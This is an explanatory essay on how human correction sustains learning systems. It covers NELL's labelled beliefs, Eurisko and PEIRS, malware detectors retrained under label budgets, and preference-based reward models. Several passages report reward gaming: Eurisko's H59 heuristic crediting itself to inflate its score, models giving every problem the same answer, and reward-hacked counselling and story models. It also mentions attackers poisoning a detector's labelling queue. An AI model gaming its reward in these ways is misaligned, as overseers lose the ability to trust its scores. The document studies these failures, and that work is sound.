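By November 2014, people had marked 85,088 of NELL's beliefs as wrong. Mitchell and colleagues calculated that this averaged 1,467 labels a month over 58 months, or 2.4 per predicate per month. The feedback was spread very unevenly over time. NELL received 31% of it in cycles 100 to 166, at about 390 labels per cycle, then about 80 per cycle over the following 720 cycles. Members of the project supplied most of the feedback in the first two years, and visitors to NELL's website supplied much of it later.

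These labels cannot include all the entries that rollback deleted, because the bulk rejections after cycle 100 alone outnumbered the labels for the whole busy period almost three to one. Rollback removed far more entries than the labels did, and it took much less effort per error.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether NELL itself had improved, using a method that avoids several problems with the 2010 figures. NELL's stored beliefs completely determined its state, so the team could recreate an old version by retraining it on the beliefs it had held then. They recreated ten versions, from cycles 166 to 886, and gave each the same 500 million web pages and access to the web as it stood in November 2014. For 31 predicates, each version ranked the new beliefs it was most confident about. The team excluded anything that people had ever labelled, then judged about 11,000 of the remaining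 predictions by hand.

Leaving out the labelled items keeps a version from scoring well just because people had told it which answers were wrong. The score then measures new-output accuracy on cases where NELL had to rely on what it had learned. Every version was also given the same text, so later versions were not at a disadvantage from earlier ones having already found the easy facts.

At cycle 886, 85% of the ten most confident predictions for each predicate were correct. With 310 predictions in all, sampling error alone gives a margin of about 4 points either way. Accuracy trended gradually upward over the ten versions, but the version from cycle 166 did better than all seven versions from cycles 261 to 731. Mitchell and colleagues thought the unusual amount of feedback just before cycle 166 had given NELL a temporary boost.

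The cycle-166 version of NELL had just trained on a recently cleaned set of beliefs, and it was more accurate than later versions on items nobody had corrected. The versions read the same text, so harder facts cannot explain the later ones' lower scores. A more likely explanation is that errors built up again in the training examples once people supplied fewer corrections. If so, this is the best evidence that correction improved NELL's ability to learn as well as the beliefs it had stored.

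However, the size of the boost is unknown because the earliest version in the test came after the burst of feedback. Testing a version from cycle 99 would have shown how well NELL read just before people began correcting it. The team also changed the program over the years, so feedback was not the only difference between versions.

The cause of NELL's long-term improvement is also unclear. By 2014, NELL had new components that searched the live web, classified images and inferred new beliefs from old ones, and it could now remove beliefs it had once accepted. The team later extended the test to November 2016 and reported that accuracy had risen over the period while human input had fallen. More frequent correction therefore cannot explain the later gains. They may have come from the new components, the accumulated labels or NELL's own learning, but the test does not separate their effects.

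The 85% from this test also measures something different from the series that ended at 87% in 2010. It covers only NELL's highest-confidence predictions, none of which people had corrected, while the 2010 figure covered everything in the store after people had deleted errors from it.

### Errors that marking beliefs did not fix

Even in 2014, accuracy varied widely between predicates. Well over 95% of NELL's 1,000 most confident predictions were correct for rivers and body parts, but fewer than half were correct for machine-learning authors and capitals of countries.

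NELL's category for machine-learning authors included other computer scientists, such as Robert Kraut, because no neighbouring category ruled them out. The same kind of gap had let languages in among the ethnic groups. A reviewer could mark these errors one at a time, but Mitchell and colleagues suggested adding a category for authors who study how people use computers. This would be more useful than correcting individual beliefs because it would supply many negative examples at once.

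In the category for positions in a sports team, NELL still accepted phrases ending in "layer" after more than four years of feedback. Marking "cloud layer" as wrong removes one example, but other entries with the same ending can still support the pattern. Some of these phrases do name positions, according to Mitchell and colleagues, so a reviewer could not simply ban the ending, and NELL could not easily tell which phrases were correct.

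A third problem was that NELL did not detect when it had found all the planets or countries. After finding the real planets, it kept searching and proposed "counter earth" and "asteroid ida". It was also still searching for countries after a year without finding a useful new one. Stopping these searches would have prevented more errors than labelling each new mistake.

### Whether NELL's need for help was a failure

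Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, criticised NELL in the 2019 book *Human Compatible* for depending on human experts to regularly remove false or meaningless beliefs, such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States. Russell wrote that NELL had confidence in only 3% of its beliefs.

In July 2017, NELL held about 117 million beliefs and had high confidence in 3.8 million of them, or about 3%. The rest were candidates with weaker evidence. The 3% figure therefore measures how selective NELL was, not how accurate its accepted facts were.

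Russell's point about experts applies better to 2010 than to the later years. The recovery to 87% followed extensive deletions by project members, who could not keep up that effort. By 2014, much of the feedback came from the public. Since 2010, people had supplied only about four labels for every 100 beliefs that NELL held with high confidence in 2014.

Tom Mitchell told the *New York Times* in 2010 that the ideal was a system able to learn continuously without human assistance, and that NELL had not reached it. But he did not regard occasional help as a defect, adding that "you and I don't learn in isolation either". The comparison fits the reviewer who tells NELL that a screwdriver is not an animal, since a child might need the same correction. It fits rollback less well, because a teacher cannot erase everything a pupil has learned about a subject since a particular date.

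## People pruning and adding rules: Eurisko and the PEIRS pathology system

NELL's reviewers mostly corrected facts, but in two older programs people corrected the rules. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began planning in 1976, invented rules for itself, and Lenat deleted the bad ones. PEIRS, the Pathology Expert Interpretative Reporting System, commented on laboratory results using only rules that a pathologist had given it. Whenever it got a report wrong, the pathologist added another rule. Because PEIRS didn't learn on its own, it shows how much work correction takes, but not how quickly errors build up without it.

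### How Eurisko's rules earned credit

Eurisko grew out of AM, an earlier program of Lenat's that started with ideas from set theory and modified them to find new mathematical concepts. AM chose what to explore using heuristics, or rules of thumb, all written by Lenat. It eventually stopped making interesting discoveries, apparently because it could not invent heuristics for the new areas it had reached. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that the new program treated heuristics like any other concept, so they could modify and combine one another.

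Each concept and heuristic had a score from 0 to 1,000, called its Worth. Eurisko raised the score of a heuristic that led to useful results and lowered the score of one that wasted computing time. When several heuristics suited a task, it generally favoured those with higher scores.

Eurisko could sometimes remove a bad heuristic without help. Because it had used a heuristic called H12 successfully many times, it tried to make a more general version. Each heuristic had a quick test for whether it might apply and a slower test for whether it did. Eurisko changed an AND in H12's quick test to an OR. The change achieved nothing, because the new version passed the quick test much more often but the slow test no more often.

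Eurisko deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented it. Most were too sweeping, so it followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept a ban on replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions and a modified ban on generalizing quick tests.

Eurisko's scores failed with H59, one of the first heuristics it invented. H59 soon had almost the highest Worth possible, and Lenat could not at first see why. Whenever Eurisko made a conjecture with a high score, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's list of discoverers. The language models that gave every problem the same answer had raised their reward in a similar way.

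Deleting H59 would not have stopped Eurisko from inventing another heuristic that did the same thing. An ordinary safeguard would not have been secure either, because the heuristics could modify any part of the program. Lenat eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not change it.

Another heuristic was that all machine-invented heuristics were terrible and Eurisko should eliminate them. By luck, this heuristic was among the first Eurisko eliminated, which ended the purge.

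### A review every 12 hours

While Eurisko designed fleets for a war game, its best-known project, Lenat reviewed its results about every 12 hours of machine time, usually in the morning after an overnight run. He deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. The project had used 1,300 hours by the time he described it, which implies more than 100 reviews.

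These reviews required more expertise than most of NELL's. Almost anyone can see that "policy relevance" is not an emotion, but H59 had an excellent score and no obvious fault, so a reviewer who deleted only low-scoring heuristics would have kept it. Finding the problem required watching H59 run and knowing how Eurisko assigned credit.

The reviews also made the scores harder to interpret. A heuristic could have a high Worth because it had produced good results or because Lenat had rewarded it. A useful heuristic that he did not understand would have been at a disadvantage.

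### The 1981 Traveller tournament

The game was Traveller, in which players design fleets of spaceships and fight battles with them. Entrants in the 1981 national tournament had a budget of a trillion credits and more than 100 pages of rules to follow. Tactics mattered little because the fleets' designs decided most battles.

Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand, including types of weapon and kinds of damage. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large, fairly fast ships, each with moderate armour and one huge gun. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that roughly this kind of fleet was best.

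Eurisko changed the designs, at first randomly, and simulated battles between the resulting fleets. After each battle, it looked for differences between the winner and the loser and wrote several rules, any of which would have favoured the winning design. It tested these rules against past battles. If more than one passed, it built new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them.

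The simulated battles gave Eurisko a check that NELL lacked, because their results did not depend on Eurisko's earlier conclusions. But Eurisko could still attribute a correct result to the wrong cause. It lowered its rating of energy guns from 500 to 100 after many simulations in which heavily armoured ships withstood them. Energy guns also cannot hit anything at long range, and Eurisko inferred that a weapon with this limitation is probably not worth buying in large numbers. Lenat thought this was a good rule, but the guns had failed mainly because of the armour.

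Over many battles, Eurisko's designs shifted towards large numbers of slow, heavily armoured ships with many small missiles. Its final fleet had 96 ships, just below the limit of 100. One was a tiny defensive ship that ordinary enemies could not hit. Eurisko had discovered the value of such a ship by accident, when the winners of a battle could not destroy the losing fleet's only survivor, a lifeboat.

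In the most common kind of battle at the tournament, Eurisko's fleet faced about 20 large ships. The first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships and the opponent with 15. After four exchanges, Eurisko had 46 and the opponent had one.

Eurisko won the tournament partly by exploiting loopholes. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledged that little of what Eurisko had found would apply to a real navy.

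The organizers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of Eurisko's best designs illegal or useless. Its more general heuristics still worked, including one that favoured values near, but not at, an extreme. Eurisko won again, this time with a fleet made up mostly of fast ships without armour.

Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. By his account, Eurisko produced all the innovative designs and recognized the importance of most of them. He recognized the rest and occasionally removed faulty rules that Eurisko would have taken far too long to correct.

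### How much of the success was Lenat's

The 60/40 split was Lenat's estimate, which he did not test. He could have restarted Eurisko with the same 20 ships and let it run without his reviews. He could also have reviewed the results of a simple random search in the same way, to see how much Eurisko's heuristics added.

Lenat expected Eurisko to correct its faulty fleet rules eventually. If he was right, his reviews mainly saved time. But H59, a heuristic that raised its own score, suggests that some faults could have lasted indefinitely, because a better heuristic might never outscore one like it.

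Lenat also influenced the result outside the reviews, by choosing the game, the 146 concepts and the starting fleet. The journalist George Johnson reported that Eurisko designed its fleet on principles it had discovered itself, with some help from Lenat, who had never played Traveller by hand. Lenat is therefore unlikely to have simply supplied winning designs from experience, but he could still have steered the search towards promising ones.

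Researchers had a similar dispute about AM. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as an example of an impressive program whose theoretical content was unclear. They found its techniques "somewhat obscure", which made it hard to tell what the heuristics had contributed. Lenat accepted many of their detailed criticisms. For example, he had listed 243 heuristics, but the program contained about 150, some of them very large, because he had combined some of those he listed.

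Lenat and Brown (1983), in *Why AM And Eurisko Appear To Work*, traced much of the meaning of AM's concepts to the programming language Lisp, which has close ties to mathematics. AM defined each concept with a short piece of Lisp, so a small change often produced another meaningful concept. For instance, AM could turn its definition of a set of sets into a definition of a list of lists by replacing "set" with "list".

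Heuristics were much harder to modify because many had conditions or actions more than a page long. Changes to these long pieces of code almost always made them worse. Over six years, Lenat divided the heuristics into smaller parts, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Eurisko regularly produced good heuristics only after this change. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) similarly concluded from Eurisko that discovery depends on a close fit between how a program stores a concept and what the concept means. On this account, Lenat's most important contribution may have been the language in which Eurisko wrote its heuristics, rather than his daily deletions.

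None of this settled the dispute. In *Lenat's AM program*, a message to an online discussion group, Dietterich (1987) complained that Lenat and his co-authors had given three different explanations for AM's successes and failures without rigorously testing any of them. They had pointed first to the heuristics, then to the representation of concepts, and finally to AM's lack of common knowledge about the world.

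Dietterich suspected that interesting concepts were so common among those AM could build that even a search without heuristics would find many of them. Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, had already written a program that rediscovered multiplication, square roots and logarithms by applying a set of operations exhaustively. This supports Dietterich's explanation of AM, but Shen may have chosen operations that made those concepts easier to find.

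The explanation fits Eurisko less well, because good results were rarer in some of its tasks. When Lenat used it to design electronic components, only about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. In mathematics, it considered about 1,000 new concepts in 500 hours and found 200 interesting ones, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics. Choosing what to keep matters more when good results are this scarce, and Lenat did some of the choosing.

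### An exception for each mistake

The PEIRS program did not invent or change its own rules, so people made the corrections. Laboratories had tried before to automate the interpretation of test results, but had found the rules hard to maintain. An expert who changes a rule to correct one patient's report can unintentionally change other patients' reports, and these side effects become harder to predict as the number of rules grows.

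Paul Compton and colleagues developed ripple-down rules to avoid this problem. When a rule gives a wrong conclusion, the expert adds an exception to it instead of changing it. The exception applies only to reports that reach the original rule. *Ripple down rules*, an article on the method, describes this as using knowledge only in the context in which the expert supplied it.

To see how a correction works, suppose a pathologist has written a rule for thyroid tests. If a patient has too little thyroid hormone and too much of the hormone that stimulates the thyroid, the program comments that the thyroid is underactive. The program stores the report that prompted this rule. The patient in that report was a 45-year-old woman taking no medication.

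Later, the program makes the same comment about a woman of 68 with similar results. But she already takes thyroid hormone tablets, so the pathologist wants the report to suggest that her dose may be too low. The program compares her report with the stored one and lists the differences, which are her age and the tablets. The pathologist chooses the tablets as the reason for the new comment, and the rule becomes:

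- If thyroid hormone is low and the stimulating hormone is high, comment that the thyroid is underactive.
  - Except if the patient takes thyroid hormone tablets, in which case comment that the dose may be too low.

The program also stores the second woman's report, in case the exception later needs an exception. The program never checks this rule for a patient who takes the tablets but has normal results, so the correction cannot affect that patient's report.

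The comparison with the stored report prevents some mistakes. The pathologist could not use the patient's sex as the reason for the exception, because both patients are women and the exception would also change the first woman's conclusion. But the pathologist could still choose a bad reason, such as the patient being over 60. That exception would leave the first woman's report unchanged, but it would give the wrong comment for every older patient who has an underactive thyroid and takes no tablets.

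The stored report therefore protects only one of the rule's earlier conclusions. If the pathologist chooses age, the error stays within this rule, and another exception can correct it, but only after someone reads one of the wrong reports.

### The work of maintaining PEIRS

PEIRS gained more than 950 rules in nine months of operation, covering thyroid tests, blood gas measurements, and several other groups of tests. One staff pathologist maintained the system alongside other duties and did not need to know how to program. *Ripple down rules* describes the work as a minor daily task of correcting wrong interpretations and keeping the rules in line with current expertise.

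At that rate, the pathologist added about five rules per working day. If each rule took five minutes, as long as NELL's reviewers spent on one category or relation, adding them all would have taken about 80 hours, or 25 minutes a day. The main work would then be reading the reports to find mistakes, some of which laboratory pathologists do anyway.

When each correction applies only in its own context, people may have to enter the same knowledge more than once. PEIRS had this problem with reports that needed several comments, which limited its use for some other common tests. If a single rule has to supply the whole text, five comments that can occur in any combination could require up to 31 different texts. People might then have to repeat a correction to one comment in many places.

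The method later came into much wider use. Beamtree (2023), which sells a system based on it called RippleDown, described 12 laboratories that processed 7.5 million reports between April and September 2011. The laboratories used 185 separate sets of rules and sent out 85.4% of the reports without a manual check. People still had to check the other 1.1 million or so, an average of roughly 500 per laboratory per day.

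The 85.4% figure measures how often the laboratories relied on the system, not how often it was right, so a wrong report that nobody checked would count towards it. To estimate accuracy, a laboratory would have to check a random sample of the reports it would otherwise have sent out unread. These checks would also catch mistakes that the correction process misses, since a pathologist cannot add an exception for an error that nobody has noticed.

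RippleDown lets pathologists choose some of the reports that people check. According to Beamtree, the system sends a report for checking if it does not recognize the pattern of results, or if the pathologist who wrote the rules wanted someone to look at results of that kind. A pathologist who is unsure about a new rule can therefore have people check its conclusions until the rule has proved reliable.

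### Why Eurisko could not use the same method

A pathologist who corrects PEIRS needs to understand the patient's results and the rule that produced the wrong interpretation, but not the other 950 rules. Lenat needed to understand much more of Eurisko, because deleting a heuristic also removed whatever it contributed to other tasks, while a heuristic he kept could alter other heuristics or their scores.

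Exceptions would have made some of Eurisko's corrections less drastic. After the failed change to H12, Eurisko banned replacing AND with OR in all heuristics, based on evidence from only one. An exception for H12 alone would have fit the evidence better, but Eurisko might then have repeated the mistake with many other heuristics before learning to avoid it. PEIRS differed because a pathologist could use medical knowledge to judge how widely a correction should apply.

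Exceptions also depend on the rules around them staying the same. The exception for patients who take tablets works because the thyroid rule above it never changes. Eurisko's heuristics could rewrite one another, so an exception that Lenat attached to one of them might have applied to something different a day later. The same can happen when a language model revises the instructions it has written for itself. In Eurisko, corrections were safe from later changes only in the small section of code that Lenat had protected after discovering H59.

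## Malware detectors corrected with a monthly budget of expert labels

Most facts that NELL's reviewers approved stayed true. Malware detectors, by contrast, are subject to concept drift, because malware writers keep changing their software to avoid detection, and harmless software changes too. People therefore have to keep labelling new examples.

Malware researchers can also measure the effect of extra human checking, because their large archives of dated apps let them replay the same months with different amounts of checking. Nobody made this comparison with NELL or Eurisko.

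### Replaying the years in order

Most of these experiments use apps for Android phones. The detector looks for features in an app's files, such as the permissions it requests and the network addresses it contacts, without running the app. Researchers first train the detector on a year of labelled apps. Each month after that, the detector classifies all of the month's new apps, and the researchers score the results. Analysts then label a fixed number of those apps, and the researchers retrain the detector with the new labels before the next month. Because the scoring comes before the retraining, each score measures new-output accuracy.

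Many earlier studies mixed apps from all years and split them at random into training and test sets. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that this had inflated published results, which included F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 combines precision, $P$, with recall, $R$, the share of malicious apps that the detector catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If a new family of related malicious apps appears in 2016, a random split puts some of its members in the training set and others in the test set, so the detector has already learned about the family before the test. In real use, it would have no examples of the family to learn from when the first members appeared.

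Pendlebury and colleagues found that testing with an unrealistic share of malware also inflates scores. For example, a detector might catch 90% of malicious apps and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If half of 1,000 apps are malicious, it catches 450 and raises 5 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.94. If only 100 are malicious, the same detector catches 90 and raises 9 false alarms, and its F1 falls to 0.90.

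In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) showed how large the hidden decline can be. Their collection holds just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. They trained four standard detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. When tested on months from those two years that were left out of training, the best detector missed 1.7% of malicious apps. It missed 51% of those from 2016 and 2017, and 64% of those from 2018 onwards. These are percentages of malicious apps only, so the share of malware in the test does not affect them.

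### The 2023 experiment

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, tested how much of this loss a monthly labelling budget could prevent. Their main collection held about 320,000 apps from 2012 to 2018, a tenth of them malicious. They trained the detector on 2012, tuned its settings on the first half of 2013, and tested it on the 66 months from July 2013 to December 2018. They also used a second collection of about 100,000 apps from 2019 to 2021, testing on the last 18 months. They tried budgets of 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels a month, the smallest being roughly 1% of a month's apps.

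The usual way to use such a budget is to label the apps on which the detector is least confident. However, a detector can be confident and wrong about a kind of malware that was not in its training data. Chen and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to represent apps as points, with members of the same malware family very close together, different malware families fairly close to one another, and harmless apps far from all of them.

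To decide whether an analyst should see a new app, the program first gives its own verdict on it. It then provisionally treats that verdict as correct and measures how badly it fits the labelled apps nearby on the map:

$$U = \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{same label}} \max(0,\, d-m) \;+\; \operatorname*{avg}_{\text{opposite label}} \max(0,\, 2m-d) \;-\; \lambda \log p.$$

Here $d$ is the distance to a labelled neighbour, $m$ is a fixed margin, $p$ is the program's confidence in its prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to that confidence. The score rises if apps with the same label are far away or apps with the opposite label are close. An app from a new family that falls between the harmless and malicious groups therefore gets a high score, and an analyst labels it. A slightly altered member of a known family gets a low score because it falls close to other members of that family.

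The table compares this method with a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that was the strongest of the older methods in most of the tests. For the SVM, analysts labelled the apps it classified with the least confidence. False alarms are the share of harmless apps that the detector flagged.

| Test period | Labels a month | Malware missed, new method | Malware missed, SVM | False alarms, new method | False alarms, SVM |
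|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018 | 50 | 15.2% | 16.9% | 0.52% | 0.61% |
| | 100 | 13.7% | 15.4% | 0.44% | 0.68% |
| | 200 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 0.48% | 0.86% |
| | 400 | 7.8% | 12.9% | 0.50% | 0.90% |
| 2020–2021 | 50 | 27.7% | 48.8% | 0.53% | 0.29% |
| | 100 | 27.4% | 43.1% | 0.41% | 0.32% |
| | 200 | 27.7% | 40.3% | 0.39% | 0.37% |
| | 400 | 21.5% | 34.7% | 0.31% | 0.43% |

On the older apps, a detector that nobody updated missed an average of 38% of malware. Chen and colleagues' method cut labelling work by a factor of eight, reaching an F1 of 89% with 50 labels a month where the best older method needed 400. But the SVM already scored 87.7% with 50 labels. The saving looks large partly because extra labels improved the older methods so little.

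The choice of apps explained only part of the improvement. With 200 labels a month, the SVM's F1 was 88.5%. The new classifier's was 91.5% when analysts labelled the apps it was least confident about, and 92.7% when they labelled the apps selected using the new score.

A ransomware family called Mecor shows how the choice of apps to label can affect accuracy. In June 2014, both detectors missed every Mecor app, and the family made up 47% of the malware they missed. The new method sent some Mecor apps to the analysts that month, and its F1 recovered from 0.83 to 0.94 in July. The SVM selected no Mecor apps among the 200 its analysts labelled each month, and its F1 stayed low for the rest of the year.

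### What the extra labels achieved

The 2013–2018 test had about 380 malicious apps a month. With 50 labels a month, the SVM caught roughly 80 more of them than the detector that nobody updated, or more than one per label. With 400 labels a month, it caught only about 16 more than with 50, or one for every 22 additional labels. From the same increase, the new method caught one more for every 12 or 13 additional labels.

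On the newer apps, the new method missed about the same share of malware with 50, 100 or 200 labels a month, but the share fell by six percentage points with 400. Eighteen test months may be too few to show whether 400 was a real threshold.

In *CITADEL*, Haque, Kamol and colleagues (2025) tested a newer detector of the same name with the same four budgets. Raising the budget from 50 to 400 labels a month increased F1 from 90.1% to 93.5% on the 2013–2018 apps, from 72.7% to 82.7% on the 2020–2021 apps, and from 70.9% to 77.7% on LAMDA. The gain was smallest on the 2013–2018 apps, where F1 was already above 90% with 50 labels a month.

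Researchers also need to know how a detector performs when people label everything, so that they can tell when more labels stop helping. Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, using Android apps from 2020 to mid-2022 and setting every detector to a 1% false-alarm rate. An SVM that nobody updated had an F1 of 80.0%, and one retrained on labels for every new app had 85.4%. With the best method of choosing which apps to label at each budget, the SVM scored 82.9% when analysts labelled 1% of new apps, 84.2% at 2%, 85.4% at 5% and 86.3% at 10%.

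The remaining 95% of the labels therefore did not improve this SVM. In that collection, 5% was about 230 apps a month, within the range that Chen and colleagues tested. A random forest scored 84.5% with 10% of the labels and 86.1% with all of them. On Windows programs, the corresponding scores were 90.4% and 91.4%.

### Careful selection and random choice

If a tenth of new apps are malicious, 50 apps picked at random include about five malicious ones. The detector would have recognized most of the other 45 as harmless anyway.

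*ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) compared the two approaches using XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees. On the 2020–2021 apps, XGBoost missed 48% of malware when given labels for 50 random apps a month, and 29% when given labels for the 50 apps it classified with the least confidence. On the 2013–2018 apps, selecting the least confident cases instead of random ones cut the share of missed malware from 24% to 16%.

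Minnei and colleagues' SVM did better with labels for a well-chosen 1% of apps than for a random 10%, saving more than 90% of the labels. On Windows programs, a well-chosen 5% gave the same F1 as a random 10%, saving about half.

But a selection method can also do worse than random choice. With 1% of the Windows programs labelled, random choice gave an F1 of 76.7%, while three methods that picked the programs the detector was least certain about gave 68% to 69%. Minnei and colleagues suggested that a small batch can be unrepresentative, for example because it contains many unusual programs. Retraining on a few labels can even make a detector worse. The Android SVM scored 78.5% after retraining on a random 1%, below the 80.0% it scored without updates.

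### Later tests of the 2023 method

Two groups have since rerun the 2023 method and found smaller gains. Alam and colleagues removed duplicate apps, which can make a test easier because the detector may already have trained on a copy. With 50 labels a month, the method's F1 on the 2020–2021 apps was 68.5%, down from 79.9% in the original experiment. XGBoost, given labels for the apps it classified with the least confidence, scored 81.3%. XGBoost also scored higher on the 2013–2018 apps, with 88.7% against 86.7% for the 2023 method. The 2023 method therefore does not always outperform simpler ones, though selecting apps carefully for labeling still generally works better than choosing them at random.

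The CITADEL team kept all the apps from the tuning period out of later retraining. With 400 labels a month, they measured 75.6% for the 2023 method on the 2020–2021 apps, compared with the 85.8% Chen and colleagues had reported. On the 2013–2018 apps, the difference was about one point.

The same team's results on LAMDA, which covers twelve years, were far worse. With 400 labels a month, the 2023 method had an F1 of 43%. It missed only 2.5% of malware but flagged 90% of harmless apps. Without updates, it had missed 84% of malware and flagged under 2% of harmless apps. This swing may mean the detector was badly tuned for the new data, so the result does not prove that 400 labels are too few. With the same budget, CITADEL missed 24% of malware and flagged 2.3% of harmless apps.

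F1 scores on LAMDA are also hard to compare across years because the share of apps that are malware varies from about half in some years to under 2% in 2024. With CITADEL's average error rates, F1 would be about 0.85 in a month when half of the apps were malicious and 0.48 in a month when 1.6% were. F1 could therefore fall between those years even if the detector got no worse.

### Detectors that label their own data

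Analysts cannot label most new apps, so researchers have also tried self-training. *DroidEvolver* (2019) introduced an Android detector that updated itself from its own verdicts without human involvement. Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues re-examined it in *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*. According to a summary by Alam and colleagues, the detector's accuracy fell sharply in tests with a realistic share of malware because it was training on its own errors. Kan and colleagues' improved version also deteriorated quickly when it had only its own labels.

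On the 2013–2018 apps, Alam and colleagues found that the improved DroidEvolver had an average F1 of 42%, while XGBoost scored 67% without any updates. Minnei and colleagues found that simpler forms of self-training also did worse than no updates. On Windows programs, a detector that was never updated scored 66%. One that labelled the 10% of new programs it was most confident about scored 60%, and one that labelled 80% scored 56%. The additional labels needed no expert, but more of them were wrong, and each retraining carried the errors into the next version.

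Alam and colleagues' system, ADAPT, shows that self-training can help if the system controls which labels it accepts. Malware changes faster than harmless software, so ADAPT sets separate confidence thresholds for the two and adjusts them over time. It also keeps the original human labels in every round of retraining. On the 2013–2018 apps, ADAPT raised a neural network's F1 from 57% to 77%, though the same kind of network scored 89% when retrained on true labels.

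Errors still accumulated. ADAPT accepts its own "malicious" labels at a lower confidence than its "harmless" ones so that it can learn from unfamiliar malware. It therefore wrongly labelled a growing share of harmless apps as malicious, especially after four years. With XGBoost, false alarms rose from 1.0% to 2.3%. The neural network was less affected by the wrong labels, and its false alarms fell. ADAPT also needed some further human work, because its developers used six months of correctly labelled apps to choose its settings.

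Stricter filtering can keep most wrong labels out of training. In *Trimming the Risk*, Abbassi, Ben Braiek and colleagues (2024) studied factory cameras that look for defects. They discarded images that the system was unsure about or that differed too much from its training images. Fewer than 9% of the wrong labels the system had made itself got through, and performance on new images improved by up to 14%. But under concept drift, a malware detector that discarded everything unfamiliar would learn nothing from families like Mecor.

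People can label the unfamiliar apps and leave the easy ones to the detector. Minnei and colleagues tried this, retraining the detector on the analysts' labels before letting it label other apps. The detector's own labels improved the results when analysts had labelled no more than about 2% of new apps, but added little with larger budgets. When Alam and colleagues added ADAPT to 50 human labels a month, F1 rose by less than one point. On the 2013–2018 apps, missed malware fell from 16% to 10%, but false alarms doubled to 0.8%.

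### Late and wrong labels

The main objection to these experiments is that their analysts are simulated. When Chen and colleagues' program selected an app for labeling, it received a verdict derived from VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. The researchers used verdicts from years after the apps appeared, assuming the verdicts were correct by then, but the program received these labels before the next month began.

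Unlike the experiments, real analysts cannot label samples with the benefit of hindsight. According to the CITADEL team, an analyst can review about 80 samples a day, so 400 labels would take one person five working days. But antivirus companies can take weeks to agree on a new variant. If the June labels for the Mecor family had arrived a month late, the detector would have kept missing it in July. Labels help most with new families, which are also the hardest to label quickly. The experiments therefore probably overstate the benefit of monthly correction most in the months when a new threat appears.

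The simulated stream of apps is also easier to label than a real one. For the 2019–2021 collection, Chen and colleagues counted an app as malicious if more than 15 antivirus programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and left out the rest. In LAMDA, an app counts as malicious if at least four programs flag it, and about 70% of the malicious apps have 12 detections or fewer, so the stricter rule would have excluded them. In practice, an analyst would have to use part of the label budget on such doubtful cases and would sometimes get them wrong.

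When the LAMDA team rechecked its malware labels, antivirus programs no longer flagged 5.2% of the 2017 apps it had first labelled malicious, 3.2% of those from 2018, and less than 1% of those from any other year. The team checked only these apps, so it could not find malware that had first been labelled harmless.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain why detectors lose accuracy. The LAMDA team repeated its tests with malware flagged by exactly four programs, then exactly five, and so on up to 13, and accuracy fell steeply over time in every version. This supports the finding that detectors need updating, but it doesn't confirm the measured benefit of each label, which depends on analysts labeling correctly and on time.

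Chen and colleagues warned that attackers could also exploit the selection process by submitting apps designed to make the detector uncertain, so that analysts would spend time labelling them. Even if every label were correct, retraining on those apps could gradually shift the detector's classifications until it let other malware through.

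## Human feedback given throughout training or only at the start

Malware detectors lose accuracy because people change the software that the detectors classify. A system that learns what people want from their comparisons of its behaviour has a similar problem, because training changes how it behaves and makes earlier comparisons less relevant. Researchers have therefore tested whether people need to give feedback throughout training or can give it all at the start.

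### Turning choices into a score

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this kind of training on simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, lasting one to two seconds each, and chose the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to give clips scores that predicted these choices. The system then practised on its own, adjusting its behaviour to earn higher scores, and people compared clips of the new behaviour.

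If the reward model gives clips A and B total scores of $r_A$ and $r_B$, it predicts that a person will choose A with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

A lead of one point means that people should choose A 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%.

The reward model saves labour because it can score far more behaviour than people could watch. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors judged less than 1% of what the systems did. Each comparison took them three to five seconds, and each experiment with real people needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

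### Why the score becomes unreliable

A reward model learns only from the samples people have compared. Training then pushes the system towards whatever behaviour scores highest, which may be unlike any of those samples. If the reward model overrates unfamiliar behaviour, the system is likely to find and repeat it. The score then keeps rising while quality falls, a problem known as reward over-optimisation.

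In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to counsel patients and another to write stories. By the end of training, about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The scores from the reward models rose throughout, while scores on separate tests of counselling and writing rose and then fell.

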